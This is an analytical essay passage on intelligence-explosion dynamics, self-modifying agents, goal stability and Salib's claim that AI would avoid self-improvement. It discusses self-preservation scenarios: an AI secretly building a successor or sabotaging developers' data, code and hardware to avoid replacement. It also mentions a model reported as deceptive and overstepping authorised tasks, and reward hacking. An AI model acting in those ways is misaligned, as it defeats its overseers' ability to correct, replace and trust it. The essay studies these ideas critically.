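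If the elasticity is above 1, returns to research greater than 1 are enough for an explosion, as in Eth and Davidson's case. If it is below 1, progress accelerates only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff would progress ever faster, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They collected figures on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per researcher. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so doubling the price of labour relative to computing led to about six times as much computing per researcher.

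They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, because leading models keep getting larger and an experiment near their scale takes more and more computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

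The two estimates imply opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. A later estimate is that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio was not a third but stayed constant, the results would not be affected, but if it changed over time, the second of the two estimates could be badly wrong.

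The transformer's history gives some support to the second version, because its advantage over the LSTM was modest in small experiments and became large only at scale. AI researchers could avoid the limit if they learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. They would have to keep improving these predictions, because a one-time improvement adds experiments without changing the condition.

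### Better researchers or more of them

Tadepalli objects that most earlier models treat research labour as a single quantity, which would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve in what he calls capability, by learning more of the tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work per unit of computing on the tasks it already knows.

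An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. The slower of the two determines whether an explosion happens, so each needs its own return above 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its yearly growth rate, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, and gets a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes just under half of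 the progress to software and gets a return of 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Capability improved fast enough in 85% of them, efficiency in 56% and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

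This model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. It also assumes that some tasks always need people. AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, though it might matter far more than this implies.

### The time around the loop

Even strong feedback takes time, because someone has to train and test each new model before it can help build the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model similar to that of Cunningham and colleagues. He defines a number that plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k:

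R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The threshold for R is 1, as it is for k. The formula doesn't include the number of people and chips, so a large laboratory can make fast progress while R is below 1, and R can pass 1 without any visible change in speed at first.

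The delay limits how fast a gain can grow. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, a small gain can become at most 1.5 times as large every six months, however many researchers the laboratory adds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that if each cycle takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can never become infinite at a finite date. That would require the cycles to shrink rapidly towards zero, as in a thought experiment by Solomonoff in which AI doubles the speed of its own chips in two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, so that their speed becomes infinite after four years.

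R can also fall again. In one of Burtsev's examples, progress gets harder as ability x approaches a limit of 1, with σ = 2/(1 − x). If χ·a stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and drops to 1 when x reaches 1/3, so the self-amplifying phase ends well before the limit. A new type of AI could raise the limit and start another phase of self-amplification.

Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and each gain at either one leads to a further 0.7 of a gain there and 0.4 at the other. Alone, each would have an R of 0.7, but together they have an R of 1.1. Hanson took this kind of exchange as a reason to doubt that one project would outgrow the rest. In Burtsev's model, it could also start an explosion across the industry when no laboratory could start one alone.

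## Goal stability against plasticity

In models of feedback such as Burtsev's, AI systems keep learning and keep working on better AI, however much each round of improvement changes them. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel suspected that such flexibility has drawbacks, and suggested that human bias and irrationality may partly reflect a tradeoff between plasticity, efficiency and stable goals. This extends his point that a flexible mind does each job less efficiently than a program built only for that job. He thought the noisiness of the human brain might keep it flexible. This noise also lets people get distracted and find things that a more methodical search would miss.

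He offered this as a guess, and it combines two problems. One is learning new things without losing old skills or the capacity to learn. The other is keeping the same aims when the design changes. Either can fail without the other. A man with amnesia may love his children as much as ever, and a woman who converts to a new religion usually forgets nothing.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses most of its skill at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same parameters, and training on the second task adjusts them only to improve performance on that task.

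A well-known remedy, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task:

total loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how strongly to protect old skills. Suppose a network has only one parameter, which should be 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, and both tasks are equally sensitive to it. Training then settles at 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the parameter ends up at 0.5. If λ is 9, it ends up at 0.1, so the network keeps the old skill and hardly learns the new one. Large networks can use different parameters for different tasks, which makes the conflict much milder, but each protected parameter leaves less room for new learning.

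Networks can also lose the ability to learn, even when they don't need to remember earlier tasks. Dohare and colleagues (2024), including Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart, and tested it on new images of the same two kinds. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a simple linear model.

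The researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. They concluded that lasting plasticity needs a random component that ordinary training lacks. This fits Kruel's guess about noise well, but it isn't evidence that plasticity conflicts with goals, because the network had the same objective, to label images correctly, in all 2,000 tasks.

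A self-improving AI could avoid both problems by training a fresh network on old and new data together, as developers often do. That takes time and computing power, and someone has to instil the old system's goals in the new one.

### Judging a change by present goals

Theorists often represent an agent's goals as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) examines whether an agent would rewrite this function if it could. The answer depends on which version of the function the agent uses to judge the future.

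Suppose a chess program could replace its utility function with one that gives every position the maximum score. If the program maximizes only the score it will receive at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to make the change and stop trying to win. The paper warns that such agents may end up pursuing only their own survival. But if the program judges the predicted results of the change by its present function, it predicts that it would lose many games and leaves the function alone, so its designers do not need to add a penalty for self-modification.

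Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski turn this idea into a training method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their system treats each new experience as a proposed change to itself. To assess the change before learning from it, the system forecasts training with and without the experience. The method aims to stop an agent from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. Earlier defences illustrate the tradeoff Kruel had in mind, because they kept the agent close to a version known to be safe and so also blocked real improvements.

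The 2016 theorem assumes that the agent knows how each change will affect it. An agent that designs a mind smarter than itself may not know this, and theorists have tried to solve this problem with proofs.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes an agent that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It has four main parts: an initial program for acting in the world, a utility function, a set of axioms, and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, and the machine's own code, including the proof searcher.

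The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. It stops when it has proved a statement of this form:

utility if the machine makes the rewrite now > utility if it keeps searching

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may change any part of the machine. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, points out that the rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

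The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore accounts for all possible later rewrites, and Schmidhuber calls the resulting change globally optimal. The machine also judges every change by its present utility function, so it meets the condition for goal stability in the 2016 theorem.

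But this optimality is relative to the axioms and to what the machine can prove from them. A Gödel machine can't use even a very helpful rewrite if no proof of its value exists. Finding proofs is also slow. The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their initial probabilities, so a technique with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand times as long as it would alone. A technique that is a 100-bit program with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is slowed by a factor of about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber's guarantee ignores constant factors like this one.

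The design requires no theory of how intelligence works beyond its rule for accepting changes. Like AIXI, it is a principle that can be stated on a page, and it has not produced an intelligence explosion. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent, replaced proof with testing.

### Löb's theorem and successors

An agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way, even with unlimited time to search. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains the problem. An agent "tiles" itself if it builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another, and so on. To trust the whole series, the first agent would have to prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

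A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Let T be a formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement in it. According to the theorem:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

The proof is short if one accepts Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

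Suppose an agent using T wants to hand over its work to a faster successor that also uses T. The successor will press a button only after proving that pressing it is safe. The first agent would like to reason that if the successor presses the button, T proves that pressing it is safe, so pressing it is safe. The last step requires a proof in T that "if T proves that pressing the button is safe, then pressing it is safe". By Löb's theorem, that proof exists only if T already proves that pressing the button is safe. The agent would have to prove in advance that each of its successor's possible actions is safe, so it would gain little from building a faster successor.

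The agent could use a stronger system, T plus an axiom that T is reliable. It could then trust a successor that uses plain T, but that successor would lack the axiom and could not trust another agent that uses T. Each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before, but an intelligence explosion needs each generation to be more capable.

The obstacle doesn't rule out every self-improvement. A Gödel machine can prove directly that a faster way of multiplying numbers gives the same answers as the old one. The obstacle arises when the value of a change depends on what a future reasoner will decide to prove.

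Löb's theorem also applies to certainty, and engineers work with new colleagues without proof that they can be trusted. An agent willing to act on good evidence could build successors without proof too, though small risks would add up. If each generation has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, and nobody corrects any errors, the chance that the goals survive 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the chance per generation is 99.9%, the goals have a 90% chance of surviving. A long series of redesigns would need either very reliable methods for passing on goals or someone outside the series to check the goals.

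### Salib's argument against self-improvement

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks that capable AI systems would understand this danger and avoid improving themselves. Most writers assume the opposite, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are equally good reasons for an AI to fear one. (He uses words like "fear" as metaphors. His argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had reasons.)

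He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The new system starts to dismantle the hardware that the old one runs on. The obvious precaution is to give the new system the same objective, the formula that scored the old one's performance in training, but this would not help if the formula gives each AI credit only for the clips it makes itself. The old system would then be competing with a stronger one.

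Salib then considers an AI that retrains itself using the same formula. This is still risky because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with its objective during training. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening locked chests. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. A paper-clip AI might similarly have come to value bending metal into clips. If it retrained itself, the new version might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting instead. It would make more paper clips but fail by the old version's standards.

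The old version could not easily copy its real goals either, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. The kind of single principle that has worked best so far is a learning algorithm that produces all of a system's abilities and goals in the same network. This makes the problem worse, because training that improves the abilities may also change the goals. A modular AI might be able to keep its goals in one part while it improved the others.

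Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: understanding the risk, improving AI, and aligning a better AI with its own goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". The systems would wait until they had solved alignment, and people would have a chance to solve it first.

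He also considers whether an arms race would push AI systems to improve themselves against their wishes, as one may be pushing people now. He thinks the systems could cooperate better than people, partly because they might be able to read one another's code and because there might be very few of them at first.

### Would AI systems refuse?

Salib's argument applies only to AI systems that care whether their goals survive. A system that aims to finish its current task may not care what its successor wants. In the 2016 analysis, an agent that maximises its reward at each step even has an incentive to change its goals. Salib accepts that people might improve AI using AI tools that are unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger. He leaves such tools out because they do not improve themselves in his sense, but Good's loop doesn't depend on that distinction.

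Current language models can explain the risks from misaligned AI, and they do much of the research at the leading laboratories. They cannot yet improve AI entirely on their own, so Salib's prediction has not been fully tested. Still, agents try to speed up the training of other models when people ask them to, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train one. Developers would probably retrain or replace a research model that refused such work.

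An AI that cares about its goals might still build a successor that may not share them. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it with a model that has a 10% chance of sharing its goals, and it could secretly build one with a 40% chance. If it cares about nothing else, building the successor is the better choice. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running obsolete models, and takes this as a reason for an AI to obstruct their research. It is an equally good reason for the AI to build a successor before they do.

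Some improvements also carry little risk of changing goals. A model keeps the same parameters when it runs on faster chips. Salib concedes that improving hardware is a "relatively limited and low-risk" kind of self-improvement, but adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice. He also thinks a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. These replies are less convincing when the AI works for a company that is already buying as many chips as it can. Code that performs the same calculations more efficiently has a similar effect and needs no factory.

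Salib argues that exact copies of an AI could become rivals, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. For example, an AI that values only the metal it bends itself has no reason to help a copy bend more. But this depends on what the AI has learned to value, and 1,000 agents running the same Claude model worked together on Fermat's Last Theorem.

If AI systems accepted only safe changes, progress would depend on how much those changes could achieve. In Tadepalli's model of research, an explosion requires gains both in efficiency and in the range of tasks that AI can do. Better chips and methods that need less computation improve efficiency. New abilities mostly come from training, which can alter goals, so a cautious AI would slow their development. This caution would matter much less once AI could do every research task, because efficiency gains might then be enough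 for an explosion.

The most serious difficulty for Salib's prediction is that developers do the training, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not ask a model's permission before they train the next one. Salib admits that people could push AI past the human level by themselves, or by running millions of human-level systems together. He suggests that AI systems might stop them by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. An AI's attachment to its goals would then be a reason to sabotage its makers, which is much less reassuring than the picture he started with.

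### When improvement destroys the ability to learn

An agent can keep its goals perfectly and still lose its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study an agent that makes any change it can prove will raise its utility immediately. The change may affect its learning algorithm, the set of rules it can learn, its architecture, its hardware, or the part that decides which changes to make. They show that such an agent may sacrifice its ability to learn for the immediate gain.

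The main concept is capacity, measured here by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate the corners of a triangle into any two groups, but no set of four points can be separated in every possible way. A family with a very high capacity can fit almost any data, including random labels, so a perfect fit to past data is no evidence that it will predict new data.

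Learning theory turns this into a guarantee. If the capacity is at most K, a learner that picks the best-fitting rule will, with probability at least 1 − δ, come within ε of the lowest error its family allows after about

m = (K + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning that it holds whatever process generates the data. If K has no limit, no number of examples is enough.

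Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a finite limit on capacity covers everything its decision rule could lead it to adopt. The October 2025 version of the paper applied the limit to each family of rules separately, which was too weak. A family containing just one rule has a capacity of 0, but an agent that can move freely among all such families can fit any data. A later version applies the limit to all the reachable rules together.

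The result also supports the point about faster hardware. Moving a learner from one ordinary computer to another changes how long it takes to learn, but not how many examples it needs. Moving it to a machine with a small fixed memory can leave it unable to learn even simple things.

To keep an agent within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose a "two-gate" rule. The agent accepts a change only if it passes both checks:

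1. **Validation.** On examples not used in training, the new version's error is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. **Capacity.** The new version belongs to a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most K(m), a limit that depends on the amount of training data.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error. Both versions' measurements could be off by that much, so under the rule only improvement beyond 2ε counts. The remainder, τ, is a real gain. Requiring it also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 40%, the lowest possible error is 30% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

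The researchers tested the rule on a small classification problem with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. They flipped 35% of the labels. The agent could modify itself by raising the degree of the polynomials it used, up to 30. An agent that accepted any increase in degree unless it raised training error ended with a test error of 0.409. The two-gate agent stopped after a few changes and ended with a test error of 0.350.

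With 35% of the labels flipped at random, no method can expect an error rate much below 0.35, so the two-gate agent did about as well as possible. Guessing gives an error rate of 0.5, so the other agent lost about two fifths of the possible improvement over guessing. This is a clear example of overfitting, but it comes from a toy problem and an average of only five runs. If the experiment's capacity limit of 31 refers to the number of coefficients in a one-variable polynomial, it would have allowed every degree up to 30, and only the validation check would have prevented overfitting.

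In a second experiment, the rules stayed fixed and the only change the agent could make was to train further. The cautious version stopped once its adjustments added up to a set total, while the other continued for 50,000 steps and developed a larger gap between its training error and its test error. Programmers have long used early stopping to limit this gap.

The theory may be too strict for real AI. Modern neural networks often have enough capacity to memorise their training data, yet they predict new data well. Wang and colleagues reply that one such network may be fine, but that the risk accumulates when an agent expands its capacity hundreds of times. They have not tested this on large networks. They also suggest letting capacity grow with the square root of the data, so that 100 times the data would allow 10 times the capacity. The Chinchilla study found that language models should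 grow in proportion to their data, which would allow 100 times the capacity. Developers who had followed the square-root rule would have missed much of the recent progress.

The proof that a rational agent will destroy its own ability to learn also relies on the special assumption that the agent's utility includes a bonus for greater capacity. Without the bonus, the agent might still cross the limit, but it would not have to. An agent that judged its changes by fresh data would have a good reason to stop.

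In the later version, the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot weaken the gates by editing the part that applies them. Lenat faced the same problem with EURISKO and prevented the program's rules from modifying a small part of it. A self-improving system may therefore need a fixed test, though not necessarily a fixed goal, to keep improving safely.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to the control of AI. Developers correct a model with human ratings, written principles and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of these methods work by teaching the model something, so they have no effect if the model has changed itself in ways that prevent further learning. Losing plasticity could make a bad goal as hard to change as a good one.

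### How well trained values carry over

Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026), bear on how reliably training instils values. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its rate of misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

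Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Teaching the model reasons seems to have carried over better than teaching it the right answers, which is encouraging if we want a model's values to hold in unfamiliar situations.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others.

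Both concern whether values spread from one situation to another within a model, and neither measures whether values survive the step from a model to its successor. At present, a successor need not inherit its values from its predecessor, because developers can train each model on the same documents and put it through the same tests. This avoids part of the Löbian problem, since the old model does not have to verify the new one, but it makes goal stability depend on the quality of the developers' training and tests.

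These tests can delay a new model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

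OpenAI's decision resembles the one Salib expects from AI systems, since the company declined to release a new system whose behaviour it did not trust. But it kept building more capable models and released a replacement within a couple of months. Such a delay slows an explosion without necessarily preventing it. With Burtsev's R at 1.5 and six-month cycles, as in the earlier example, a gain can grow 2.25-fold in a year. If alignment problems add a month to every cycle, the gain can still double in that time.

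The effect could be smaller if a company keeps using an unreleased model for its own research, because the model would still help build the next one. It could be larger if the model is deceptive or exceeds its instructions, because people would then have to check more of its work, and their time is already a bottleneck.
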